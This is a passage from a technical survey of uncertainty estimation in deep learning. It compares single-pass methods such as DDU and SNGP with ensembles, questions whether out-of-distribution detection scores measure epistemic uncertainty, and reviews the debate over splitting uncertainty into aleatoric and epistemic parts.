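| SNGP | not run | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| DUE | not run | 0.958 | not run |
| DDU | not run | not run | 0.979 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.933 | 0.967 | 0.977 |

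In each study the new method was the best of the single-pass methods, and in the last one DUQ and SNGP did slightly worse than a plain softmax network. The scores are not comparable across columns because the networks and training differ. Researchers also dispute whether these scores measure epistemic uncertainty. On harder data DDU's lead over the ensemble was sometimes larger (0.875 against 0.795 with CIFAR-100 as the familiar set), but no method did well on ImageNet-O, a set of photographs chosen to be difficult. DDU scored 0.59 there with a standard network, and softmax entropy performed at chance level.

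DDU adds almost nothing to the running time. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation* (2021) reports that labelling every pixel of an image takes about 263 milliseconds with DDU, 275 with a softmax network and 876 with an ensemble. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation, still implements DDU and DUQ essentially as originally described.

### Finding errors on shifted data

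In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021), Postels, Segu and colleagues at ETH Zurich, the Technical University of Munich and Google tested whether single-pass methods can also identify wrong predictions. They trained classifiers on ordinary images, corrupted the test images with increasing severity and measured how well each uncertainty score separated wrong predictions from right ones. They call this calibration, though it concerns only the ranking of errors. The last two columns are for labelling every pixel of street scenes. The Cityscapes images are real photographs with added corruption, and the CARLA images come from a driving simulator in which the researchers varied the rain and the height of the sun.

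| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Cityscapes | CARLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| MC dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | did not converge | did not converge | did not converge |

DDU was the worst in every column, and in the simulator its density ranked errors slightly worse than chance. Postels and colleagues report that SNGP was the only single-pass method to beat softmax entropy consistently. Their figures support this on three of the four data sets, but on CARLA SNGP and softmax entropy were level.

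In the cat and dog example, ranking by density treats the safer prediction as the more doubtful one. An animal with the feature −4.5 lies on the far side of the cats from the dogs and is almost certainly a cat, but its density is 0.009. The blurred animal at 0 has a higher density, 0.054, although it is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. SNGP's output combines the distance to the decision boundary with the distance to the training data, and *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a follow-up to SNGP, argues that users need both.

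The comparison is somewhat unfair to DDU, which Postels and colleagues scored by density alone. Mukhoti and colleagues intended density for rejecting inputs and softmax entropy for judging the rest. They propose calibrating the softmax with temperature scaling, but *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that such corrections can make calibration worse under severe shift. DDU would then depend on the density threshold to reject every badly shifted input before its softmax output is used.

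Single-pass methods also use only one network, so unlike an ensemble, they cannot represent several explanations of the same data. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes this as a limitation of all such methods and recommends them mainly where speed is critical.

### The distance constraint or the features

All these methods except DUQ rely on spectral normalisation, but the evidence that it is responsible for their performance is mixed. In the DUE study, deep kernel learning scored 0.498 and 0.876 in two versions without the constraint, and 0.959 and 0.958 with it. However, the unconstrained versions also used an older network without residual connections, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of spectral normalisation.

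When Mukhoti and colleagues removed spectral normalisation but kept the residual network, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN fell from 0.979 to 0.961. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, it stayed at 0.875 against SVHN but fell from 0.831 to 0.781 against Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs. They concluded that the residual connections probably matter more than spectral normalisation. This fits the theory, in which the lower bound depends on the x that the residual connection adds, and their finding that spectral normalisation made almost no difference in a network without residual connections.

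In experiments on rotated digits, Postels and colleagues varied the strength of the distance-preserving constraint. If preserving distances improved the uncertainty estimates, a stronger constraint should give better ones. For DUQ, stronger penalties went with worse error rankings (correlation −0.83). They found a clear positive relation only for their own method, which makes the features retain enough information to reconstruct the input. They suspect that the ordinary pixel distance between two images, which the constraint preserves, has little meaning.

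Pretraining on broad data is another way to keep information that a narrow classifier would discard. Liu and colleagues trained BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained on general text, to recognise 150 kinds of request to a chat assistant, then tested whether it could detect requests of any other kind. The AUPR was 0.757 for plain BERT, 0.733 with spectral normalisation alone, 0.831 with the Gaussian process output layer alone and 0.880 with both. The ensemble of ten scored 0.862. On these pretrained features, the output layer improved detection more, and spectral normalisation helped only in combination with it.

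*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found a similar benefit from the output layer in models pretrained on satellite images. The study trained small classifiers on top of these models and tested them under increasing cloud cover. Under heavy cloud, temperature scaling barely changed one model's calibration error (0.400 before and 0.403 after), and ensembles of the small classifiers helped only partly. A Gaussian process with inducing points, the kind of output layer that DUE uses, roughly halved the model's overconfidence at similar accuracy. The study compared output layers but not feature extractors, so it is evidence for the Gaussian process but does not measure the separate contribution of the distance constraint in large pretrained models.

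## Whether out-of-distribution detection scores validate epistemic uncertainty, 2018–2026

Researchers compared single-pass methods with ensembles mainly by how well their uncertainty scores separated CIFAR-10 photographs from SVHN house numbers. In this kind of test, they train a network on one data set, then score that set's test images and images from a second data set with different classes, the out-of-distribution (OOD) set. In use, a detector would reject every input whose score passes a threshold. Researchers usually report the AUROC, which covers all thresholds, instead of choosing one. Some report the false positive rate at 95%, the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of the familiar images.

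A high AUROC is direct evidence that a score separates the two data sets tested. Many researchers also treat it as evidence about epistemic uncertainty. In *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning (2021) list seven papers that used such benchmarks to evaluate new approximate inference methods. They argue that this practice gives the false impression that the exact posterior is good at detecting OOD data. The practice continued in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal's 2025 doctoral thesis at Oxford Brookes University, which presents better OOD detection as part of the evidence for a new kind of network designed to represent epistemic uncertainty.

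Inferring that a score measures epistemic uncertainty because it separates two data sets requires further assumptions. The network must have knowledge about the familiar images and lack it about the out-of-distribution ones. Epistemic uncertainty must rise wherever knowledge is lacking. The score must respond to that lack of knowledge and not to some other difference between the data sets. The out-of-distribution images must also be typical of the unfamiliar inputs that the network will receive in use.

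### A score that measures image style

Suppose a network classifies photographs of animals and vehicles, and the out-of-distribution images show house numbers, usually on plain backgrounds. An invented score, the share of the image that is plain background, gives these values.

| Image | Score | Network's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photograph A | 0.1 | wrong |
| Photograph B | 0.2 | right |
| Photograph C | 0.3 | right |
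| Photograph D | 0.4 | wrong |
| House number 1 | 0.7 | no right answer available |
| House number 2 | 0.8 | no right answer available |
| House number 3 | 0.9 | no right answer available |

Every house number scores higher than every photograph, so the AUROC for out-of-distribution detection is 1. Among the photographs, the score ranks the wrong answer above the right one in two of the four pairs, so the AUROC for detecting errors is 0.5. Referring the two highest-scoring photographs to a person would remove one of the two errors, the same as random referral would on average. The score uses only the pixels, so it cannot measure what the network has learned, and its out-of-distribution AUROC would be the same for an untrained network.

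### The case for the test

A network trained only on animals and vehicles has no evidence about house numbers, so the weight settings that fit its training data have had no reason to agree about them. In one well-understood model, a Gaussian process with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, the link between unfamiliarity and epistemic uncertainty is close to exact. The kernel measures the similarity of two inputs by their distance, k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2l²), and the variance at a new input x* is

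σ²(x*) = k(x*, x*) − Σ_i β_i(x*) k(x*, x_i)

where the x_i are the training inputs and the weights β_i depend on the data. The first term is 1 everywhere. The sum adds up similarities to the training inputs, much as an estimate of their density would. As D'Angelo and Henning put it, the uncertainty is roughly a constant minus the density of the training data, although they warn that the analogy probably fails for inputs with many dimensions.

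The test is also useful because nobody can look up the correct epistemic uncertainty of an image classifier. Izmailov and colleagues needed 512 chips to approximate it closely for networks of practical size. The detection test instead checks whether a method's scores are higher for house numbers than for ordinary photographs, as the correct values should be. It needs no labels for the OOD images and no retraining, and it works for any method that produces a score. It can also expose faults, such as the confident digit labels that dropout gave to some letters in Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' test. Rejecting inputs that belong to none of a classifier's classes is useful whatever the score measures.

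### Likelihood and simple images

A detector can work without a classifier. In 1994 Bishop proposed modelling the density of the training inputs and refusing to predict where that density is low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested this idea at DeepMind in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), using Glow, a generative network that computes an exact density for each image. They measured density in bits per dimension, the average number of bits needed to encode one pixel value, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

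| Training set | Test images from the same set | OOD images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST digits) |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN house numbers) |

Glow, a generative model, gave higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 photographs when it was trained on CIFAR-10. The difference was about 3,300 bits per image, summed over 3,072 pixel values. Models trained on celebrity faces or ImageNet also gave higher likelihoods to house numbers, and two other kinds of generative model gave the same result on the pairs in the table. But a model trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 photographs, so a detector can pass or fail on the same pair of datasets depending on which one it was trained on.

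Nalisnick and colleagues looked in Glow's formula for the cause of the high likelihood it gave to images of house numbers. The formula multiplies the density of a transformed image by a volume factor. The volume factor accounted for the high likelihood, but a version of Glow with a constant volume factor had the same problem.

*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) attributes it to the entropy of the images. If Q is the distribution of the OOD images and p is the model's density, the average log-likelihood is

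E_Q[log p(x)] = −KL(Q ‖ p) − H(Q)

The KL divergence grows as the OOD distribution Q departs from the model, which lowers the likelihood, as a detector requires. But when the OOD images are simple and alike, the entropy H(Q) is low, which raises the likelihood and can outweigh the divergence. Suppose a model exactly matches familiar data drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the OOD data are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The model assigns an average log-likelihood of −1.42 to the familiar data and −0.92 to the OOD data. Using low likelihood to detect OOD inputs then gives an AUROC of 0.06, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

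*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) shows the same effect on real images from SVHN, adding random noise to raise their entropy. Likelihood detected the images poorly with almost no noise, but the AUROC quickly approached 1 once the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 0.01. The images were out-of-distribution for the model with or without noise, so the AUROC tracked their entropy.

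These experiments show that two image sets can differ in ways that largely determine a score but have little to do with what the model has learned. They used likelihoods, so they don't show that a classifier's predictive entropy or mutual information fails.

### Uncertainty about the label

Kirsch, Mukhoti and three colleagues from the Oxford group and its circle made a narrower objection in *On Pitfalls in OoD Detection* (2021). They showed that predictive entropy does not distinguish ambiguous in-distribution inputs from out-of-distribution ones. The problem is hard to see on benchmark datasets because their curators have removed most ambiguous images. Kirsch and colleagues made it visible with Dirty-MNIST, a version of the MNIST digits with many ambiguous examples.

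The supplement to Mukhoti and colleagues' DDU paper lists the scores used in a sample of published detection papers. Many of these papers relied only on entropy or confidence, and only two tried mutual information with deep ensembles. Much of the published evidence from detection therefore concerns total uncertainty and cannot show that a method captures the epistemic part.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier trained only on familiar classes is the wrong tool for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Scores based on its outputs measure uncertainty about which familiar label to assign, and scores based on its features measure distance from the features of its training data. Neither measures the probability that an input came from a different distribution. The team is based at New York University and Capital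 One and includes Tim Rudner, formerly of the Oxford group.

They tested feature-based and output-based scores where the difference should matter. A network trained to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, with 95% accuracy, was shown pictures of dogs. It had never needed the features that separate dogs from cats, and a distance score on its features detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537, an example of feature collapse in an ordinary network. The opposite problem occurs when familiar inputs produce high uncertainty. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, and output-based scores separated these from OOD photographs with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, such scores also accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average.

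Li and colleagues found similar results in language. They trained a model to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, then tested it on two other data sets. The detector accepted over 95% of the examples from one, SNLI, and over 92% from the other as in-distribution. The SNLI result is weak evidence of a fault, because SNLI covers the same task and a model that transfers well should be confident on its examples.

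They objected that epistemic scores get worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs as in-distribution training data accumulate. With enough data, the posterior concentrates on one setting of the weights, so the sampled networks agree on every input and none stands out as unfamiliar. They illustrated this with a single Bayesian layer on top of features learned from ImageNet, classifying airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, detection worsened until it approached that of an ordinary network.

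Li and colleagues' argument holds only if familiar data eventually determine the network's predictions on unfamiliar inputs, which is plausible for one layer on frozen features. With a flexible network, many functions can still agree on the training distribution and differ elsewhere, like the steering models that Henning describes. More data from driving on the road would not determine what those models predict off it. Where the argument does apply, though, the AUROC of a correct estimate would fall as data accumulate, because epistemic uncertainty is supposed to fall.

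### When exact inference fails the test

D'Angelo and Henning asked whether a network with a near-exact posterior would necessarily pass an out-of-distribution detection test. They begin with a model that allows only two functions, g and h, which differ at every input. If the training data show that g is correct, the posterior gives g probability 1, and epistemic uncertainty is zero everywhere, including at inputs far from the data. The AUROC is therefore 0.5, even though the inference is exact.

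Real networks allow far more functions, and the prior determines how those functions behave away from the data. D'Angelo and Henning ran exact inference on infinitely wide networks, using the equivalent Gaussian processes. On a two-dimensional problem with two clusters of points, the uncertainty of a network with ReLU units did not follow the training data. A network with cosine units, whose kernel resembles the RBF kernel, had low uncertainty near the data and high uncertainty elsewhere. HMC on networks of ordinary width gave similar patterns, so approximation error did not explain the results. In a one-dimensional problem, changing only the variance of the prior on the weights greatly changed the uncertainty away from the data, though both versions fitted the data well.

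They also ran exact inference for a ReLU network on pairs of handwritten digits, with pictures of clothing as OOD inputs. The most uncertain digit had much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain piece of clothing. This comparison uses only the two extremes, so it shows that the uncertainties overlap but not how often. Izmailov and colleagues' HMC networks did well at OOD detection on their image benchmarks. Exact posteriors can therefore do well or badly at OOD detection, depending on the prior and the data.

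A prior that improves prediction can make out-of-distribution detection worse. D'Angelo and Henning fitted data from a repeating pattern with an RBF kernel and with a periodic kernel. The periodic model's test error averaged 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the RBF model, though results varied considerably between runs. The periodic model was also confident far from the data, because its kernel extends the pattern there. It would therefore fail as an out-of-distribution detector, even though its confidence is justified if the pattern continues.

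A low AUROC for out-of-distribution detection may come from an accurate posterior under a prior that extends the pattern in the training data to new inputs, and a high one may come from a poor approximation that happens to be uncertain on the chosen images. Counting either result as evidence about the inference requires knowing how the exact posterior behaves on the same inputs.

### Choice and contamination of the OOD set

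The term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) covers inputs as different as a scan from another hospital, a rotated digit and a house number shown to an animal classifier. In *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal (2022) argue that this ambiguity lets researchers believe they have made general progress on OOD data when their progress is limited to certain cases. They distinguish transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions, and provide a template for stating which kinds of shift a study covers.

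*Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* (2023) separates OOD inputs with no familiar label from those whose appearance has changed but whose label has not. A good classifier should still confidently classify a slightly blurred cat as a cat, so a benchmark that rewards high uncertainty on such images penalises robustness. When Li and colleagues trained a network to be uncertain on a collection of outlier images, detection improved on most OOD sets with new classes, but accuracy on images with unchanged labels and altered appearance fell by more than 10%.

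Even within one kind of shift, success on one OOD set may not carry over to another. Li and colleagues chose the 32 combinations of features that best separated ImageNet from a set of similar photographs with new classes. This raised the AUROC on that set but lowered it considerably on sets of textures and of plants and animals. On average across four networks, choosing features to suit the OOD set improved a distance score by more than ten percentage points, but a user cannot make that choice without knowing which unfamiliar inputs will arrive. Combining feature scores with output scores didn't help consistently. A method's rank can therefore depend on the pair of datasets its developers picked.

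Some OOD test sets contain classes from the training data. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audits a collection of scanned documents used to train document classifiers. Later studies had used receipts and business cards as OOD documents, but the collection's "budget" category contains receipts and its "resume" category contains business cards. A classifier that correctly accepted these documents as familiar therefore received a lower score. The collection's creators had not published definitions of its categories, so researchers had no definitions to check for this overlap.

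Errors in scoring can also produce a high AUROC. McNamara (2026), in *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning*, examined methods that train a language model to output an amount of evidence for each answer to a multiple-choice question. Their uncertainty score, called vacuity, is

u = K / S

where K is the number of answer options and S is the total evidence plus K. With four options and 16 units of evidence, S is 20 and u is 0.20. If the program counts five options for the same question and leaves S alone, u becomes 0.25, although the model's answer has not changed.

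Published code had similarly counted four options for the familiar questions and five for two OOD sets, in which over 99% of the questions have only four. McNamara reran the code with the correct number, and the AUROC of one method on one of these sets fell from 0.961 to 0.596. The setting had passed from one project's code to at least two others. It applied to all the methods compared within each paper, so their ranking may hold even though the absolute figures are wrong. The OOD questions were about science, like the familiar ones. On mathematics questions, the corrected AUROC was 0.865, which suggests that the score can detect a larger change of subject.

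### Detection and error-finding

A detector that rejects unfamiliar inputs is useful to a clinic or a carmaker if it also prevents wrong answers. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) compared monitors, programs that check a network's outputs while it runs, on detecting unfamiliar inputs and on catching errors. Very good detection results could give a false impression of safety, and ranking monitors by detection did not identify the one best at catching errors.

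DDU's high out-of-distribution detection score did not indicate how well its density score would find errors. DDU separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN slightly better than an ensemble of five models. But when Postels and colleagues used its density score to find errors on corrupted images, which its developers had not intended, it did worse than plain softmax entropy.

In the eye-scan trials, by contrast, predictive entropy could not separate Indian from American photographs, yet referring the half of the Indian scans on which the deep ensemble was most uncertain would have removed most of its errors. An out-of-distribution detection benchmark would have given the ensemble a poor score on this shift, even though its uncertainty was useful for choosing which scans to refer.

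### Other tests of epistemic uncertainty

Four other tests already used in this literature, and one that D'Angelo and Henning propose, check different parts of the claim.

| Test | What it measures | What a good result leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closeness to a near-exact posterior | Quality of the approximate inference | Whether the prior is sensible |
| Known data-generating process | Match between uncertainty and what the data determine | Whether the result holds for large networks |
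| Selective prediction | Ranking of errors | Which kind of uncertainty does the work |
| Active learning | Value of the labels the score selects | Whether the estimates have the right size |
| Sampling inputs with low uncertainty | Whether those inputs resemble the training data | Whether the model is right about them |

Comparison with HMC is the most direct check on a method that claims to approximate the posterior, but it also takes the most computation. In light of D'Angelo and Henning's results, agreement with HMC supports a claim about inference under a given prior, and the prior still needs separate justification.

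When the data-generating process is known, researchers can check which test values can be determined from the training data. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) uses a function of two inputs that depends on u = x² + y² and repeats whenever u increases by 2π. The training data cover u from 1 to 4.84, which is 61% of one period. Of the test points farther out, 56.3% match a covered value of u after subtracting a multiple of 2π. The training data and the repetition together determine the function's value at those points, but not at the other 43.7%.

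A detector based on distance from the training data rejected all these points, 56.3% of them wrongly. An ensemble of six networks had an average error above 4 on both groups, although the function's values stay between −1 and 1. The disagreement between the networks was only about a quarter of the ensemble's error. A formula recovered from the training data was almost exactly right wherever the data determined the answer. Distance from the data therefore differs from lack of knowledge, and the size of the difference depends on the model's assumptions. The problem is artificial, since few real tasks have a simple formula to recover.

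Selective prediction comes closest to what a hospital or driver needs, but evaluating it requires labelled examples from the setting where the model will be used. Accurate classification and better estimates of aleatoric uncertainty also raise the score, so a high score does not necessarily reflect good estimates of epistemic uncertainty.

Active learning avoids some of that problem, since a label for a noisy input teaches the model little. But Bickford Smith and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) that the BALD score can help to choose data even when it is a very inaccurate estimate of how far uncertainty would eventually fall with more data. They also call it misleading to imply, as Kendall and Gal did, that epistemic uncertainty must rise on inputs unlike the training data. The detection test relies on that premise.

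OOD inputs include everything outside the training distribution, so no handful of data sets can represent them. D'Angelo and Henning therefore suggest reversing the usual protocol by generating inputs on which the model has low uncertainty and comparing them with the training data. If the generated inputs look like training data, that is strong evidence that the model is confident only where it has data. The two found that Bayesian networks generally fail this test. The periodic model would also fail, although its confidence far from the data may be justified.

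### What a high AUROC supports

A high AUROC is evidence that, for one trained network, one score and one pair of data sets, some threshold rejects many of the OOD inputs and few of the familiar ones. A company that expects similar OOD inputs can use the score as a filter, after checking how many false alarms it would raise when such inputs are rare. The evidence extends to other unfamiliar inputs only to the extent that the result holds across several OOD sets that the developers did not use to tune the method.

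Developers could make the figure more informative with little extra work. They could report the AUROC of a score computed from pixels alone, which would show how much of the separation can be explained by image style. They could also include ambiguous images of familiar classes and check whether the OOD set contains any familiar classes.

More data should, by definition, reduce epistemic uncertainty, so developers could test whether the score measures it by adding labelled examples from the OOD set to the training data and retraining. An epistemic score should then fall on new examples from that set. The flat-background score would stay at 0.7 to 0.9 on house numbers however many of them the network learned to read.

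## The dispute over splitting uncertainty in two, 2023–2026

Some tests of an uncertainty score add data and check whether the score falls. These tests rely on defining epistemic uncertainty as the part of uncertainty that more data would remove. From 2023, researchers disputed that definition and the formulas commonly used to measure epistemic uncertainty.

Gal's programme treated high epistemic uncertainty as a reason to distrust the model on an input and collect labels for similar inputs, and high aleatoric uncertainty as a reason to accept that the input did not determine the answer. If an estimate counts epistemic uncertainty as aleatoric, BALD subtracts it and skips the examples the model most needs to learn from, and a monitor that checks only epistemic uncertainty does not flag the input.

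### Mutual information as a measure of ignorance

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues accepted the standard formula as mathematics but denied that its parts measure the two kinds of uncertainty (*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, 2022, published at a conference in 2023). They argued that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should be highest when the model has no information, and should not change when a belief shifts without becoming wider or narrower.

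With two classes, cat and dog, a model's belief is a distribution over the probability that an animal is a cat. The formula gives these values, in bits, for four such beliefs.

| Belief about the probability of "cat" | Total | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anywhere from 0 to 1, all equally likely | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Either exactly 0 or exactly 1, equally likely | 1 | 0 | 1 |
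| Anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, all equally likely | 1 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 0.4, all equally likely | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.07 |

Statisticians often represent complete ignorance with a belief spread evenly from 0 to 1, yet the formula counts most of that belief's uncertainty as noise. Mutual information is highest for a model that has ruled out everything except 0 and 1. Two beliefs of the same width, 0.4, also get different values. Wimmer and colleagues concluded that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

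A defender can answer that the model split between 0 and 1 should get the highest value, because a single label would decide between them. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) treats this as a conflict between definitions. Some researchers define epistemic uncertainty by how many models remain possible, others by how much those models disagree. A density score such as DDU's depends on neither, so it could be high or low for the same belief.

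The objection to the aleatoric part is harder to answer. Expected entropy averages the noise over every hypothesis that remains possible under the model, so when epistemic uncertainty is high, the noise estimate is unreliable too. Wimmer and colleagues give the example of a model that has seen no data, whose total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If the two have the same maximum and the parts must sum to the total, the aleatoric part is zero, even if the labels are in fact coin tosses. They suggest that the difference between total and epistemic uncertainty is at best a lower bound on the noise.

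Their experiments partly support their claims. As they increased the training set from 1% to 100% of the available images, the estimated aleatoric uncertainty started high and fell in three of four cases, although the images were equally noisy throughout. When they shrank handwritten digits to 3 × 3 pixels, accuracy fell sharply, but the estimated epistemic uncertainty of an ensemble of ten networks hardly changed. This second result is weaker evidence of a fault, because shrinking an image destroys information that adding more images of that size would not restore.

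The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depended on the method. Networks were trained to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then tested on random polygons. The ensemble raised its estimates of both kinds of uncertainty. A Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around the weights of one trained network, put nearly all the increase in the epistemic part.

### Several quantities under one name

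In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues trace much of the confusion to 2016 and 2017 work by Gal and his co-authors that popularised the two terms in machine learning. That work used "epistemic" for the entropy of the weights, for the mutual information between label and weights, and for how much unlimited new data would reduce the entropy of a prediction.

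Uncertainty about a model's weights can differ from uncertainty about its predictions. Weights on a pixel that is always black, for instance, never lose their entropy, but they do not affect predictions on images where that pixel is black. Mutual information is only an estimate of how much unlimited data would reduce uncertainty.

"Aleatoric" has been just as ambiguous. Suppose a classifier can draw only straight boundaries and the true boundary is curved. The classifier stays uncertain near the curve even if the labels contain no noise. Kirchhof and colleagues note that this uncertainty is aleatoric under some definitions, because more data would not remove it, and epistemic under others, because a better class of models would.

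### Uncertainty as the expected loss of the best action

Bickford Smith and colleagues propose to start from a decision. Let a be an action, z the unknown fact on which its result depends, and ℓ(a, z) the loss. The uncertainty in a model's beliefs is the expected loss of the action that looks best under them:

h = min_a E[ ℓ(a, z) ]

The choice of uncertainty measure, h, follows from the decision. If the action is to predict a number and the loss is squared error, h is the variance. If the action is to state a probability distribution and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true outcome, h is the entropy.

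Consider an eye clinic where, with invented costs, clearing a diseased eye costs 10 and referring a healthy one costs 1.

| Probability of disease | Expected loss if cleared | Expected loss if referred | Uncertainty h | Entropy (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.9 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Entropy peaks at a probability of 0.5, where the clinic would refer without hesitation, but the clinic's own uncertainty peaks near 0.09, where the two actions are about equally bad.

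The reduction in uncertainty from new data is the present h minus the expected h after learning from them. Suppose the probability is 0.2, and new labelled scans have a three in four chance of moving it to 0.05 and a one in four chance of moving it to 0.65. The expected h then falls from 0.8 to 0.46. If other scans were equally likely to move the probability to 0.15 or 0.25, the expected h would stay at 0.8, because the clinic would refer the patient in either case. Expected entropy would still fall by 0.01 bits.

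If the amount of new data grows without limit, h splits into a reducible and an irreducible part. This split can be made for any learning method, though it depends on that method, the loss and how the new data are collected. The standard formula, by contrast, requires a model with random weights and assumes exact Bayesian updating. In practice nobody has unlimited data or knows exactly what future data will look like, so Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend estimating the reduction in h from a limited amount of new data. BALD and EPIG are both estimates of this kind, in which the model simulates the labels.

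### A poor estimate that selects useful labels

Such an estimate can be far from the truth. For example, a model that knows nothing about a coin holds the belief in the first row of the earlier table, so its BALD score is 0.28 bits. If the coin is fair, the entropy of the next toss stays at 1 bit even after unlimited tosses, so the true reduction is 0. If the coin always lands heads, the true reduction is 1 bit. The score averages the reduction over all the coins the model considers possible.

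Bickford Smith and colleagues simulated a fair coin and compared the BALD score with the true values after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tosses. With few tosses, the score was a coarse estimate of the long-run reduction in predictive entropy. It was closer to the information one more toss would actually give about the model's parameters.

This may explain why BALD works in active learning, where only a few labels are chosen at a time. In experiments on their earlier active learning tasks, BALD selected better labels than predictive entropy, even though predictive entropy tended to estimate the long-run reduction better. They do not claim this holds in every setting.

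### When all the sampled models share a mistake

Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. Five networks, trained from different starting points, all learn to classify by the background. Shown a cow on a beach, they give "camel" probabilities of 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.99. The predictive entropy is 0.141 bits, the expected entropy is 0.140, and the mutual information is 0.002. Mutual information this low is usually taken to mean that there is almost nothing left to learn about the image.

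The developers then add a few hundred labelled photographs of cows on beaches and retrain, and the average probability of "cow" rises from 0.02 to 0.95. The new data reverse the prediction, although the mutual information was close to zero. The entropy of the prediction rises from 0.14 to 0.29 bits, so uncertainty actually increases. The prediction is nevertheless closer to the truth, as the negative logarithm of the probability given to "cow" falls from 5.6 bits to 0.07. BALD could not have predicted this, because it uses the networks to simulate the label of the beach photograph, and they would simulate "camel".

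Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty*, describe the same problem for regression. For a squared error, the expected loss at an input splits into

noise + variance of the predictions + bias²

Variance comes from the particular training sample and from random choices in training, such as the starting weights. Bias is the gap between the average prediction and the truth. An ensemble trained on one data set varies only the random choices, so it leaves out both bias and the variation between training samples.

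Jiménez and colleagues tested this on a function that oscillates rapidly where data are scarce and is smooth where data are plentiful. They trained networks on 20 resampled data sets, with 10 sets of starting weights for each. As the data sets grew, the variance of the predictions fell, but in the oscillating region the average prediction was still far from the truth. A model that misses the oscillations treats them as noise, so its aleatoric estimate is too high and its epistemic estimate is too low. They conclude that an estimate of noise is meaningful only once the epistemic uncertainty is known to be small. Their test requires knowing the true function, which a developer does not know.

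### Data from the wrong place

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a case where mutual information, the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty, contradicts the standard definition of it as uncertainty that more data can reduce. A hidden bit J is 0 or 1 with equal probability. At location A, labels are coin tosses whatever J is, and at location B the label equals J. All the training data come from A. The mutual information between J and a label at B stays at 1 bit however many labels arrive from A, but a single label from B reduces it to zero.

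The uncertainty about B is entirely epistemic when measured by mutual information, but not epistemic at all if the term means "removable with more training data". Young therefore separates uncertainty that more of the same data would remove from uncertainty that only a different source of data would remove. The case is extreme, but a similar problem arises in practice when a small share of the data comes from B, because the number of samples needed grows in inverse proportion to that share.

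Ensembles did not reveal the problem. Young used a version in which labels at B match J 90% of the time, so the true mutual information is 0.53 bits. The disagreement among eight small networks fell from 0.33 bits after 10 training steps to 0.0005 after 30,000, because the best prediction at B with J unknown is 50/50 and all eight converged on it. An ensemble with half its members predicting from each value of J would have given the correct 0.53 bits.

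Young also analysed linear models with more weights than training examples, where many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. How much an ensemble of these models disagrees depends on the spread of their starting weights. If that spread is twice the prior's, the ensemble's variance is four times the exact posterior variance.

### Defining the split relative to a model and a data source

Most of these objections are to the claim that the split is a fixed property of an input. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) defends the distinction by arguing that it is unambiguous within a given model of analysis, but that the same source of uncertainty can change category in another. Kirchhof and colleagues cite an older version of this view by the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who held that modellers use the two labels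 to tell others which uncertainties they intend to reduce.

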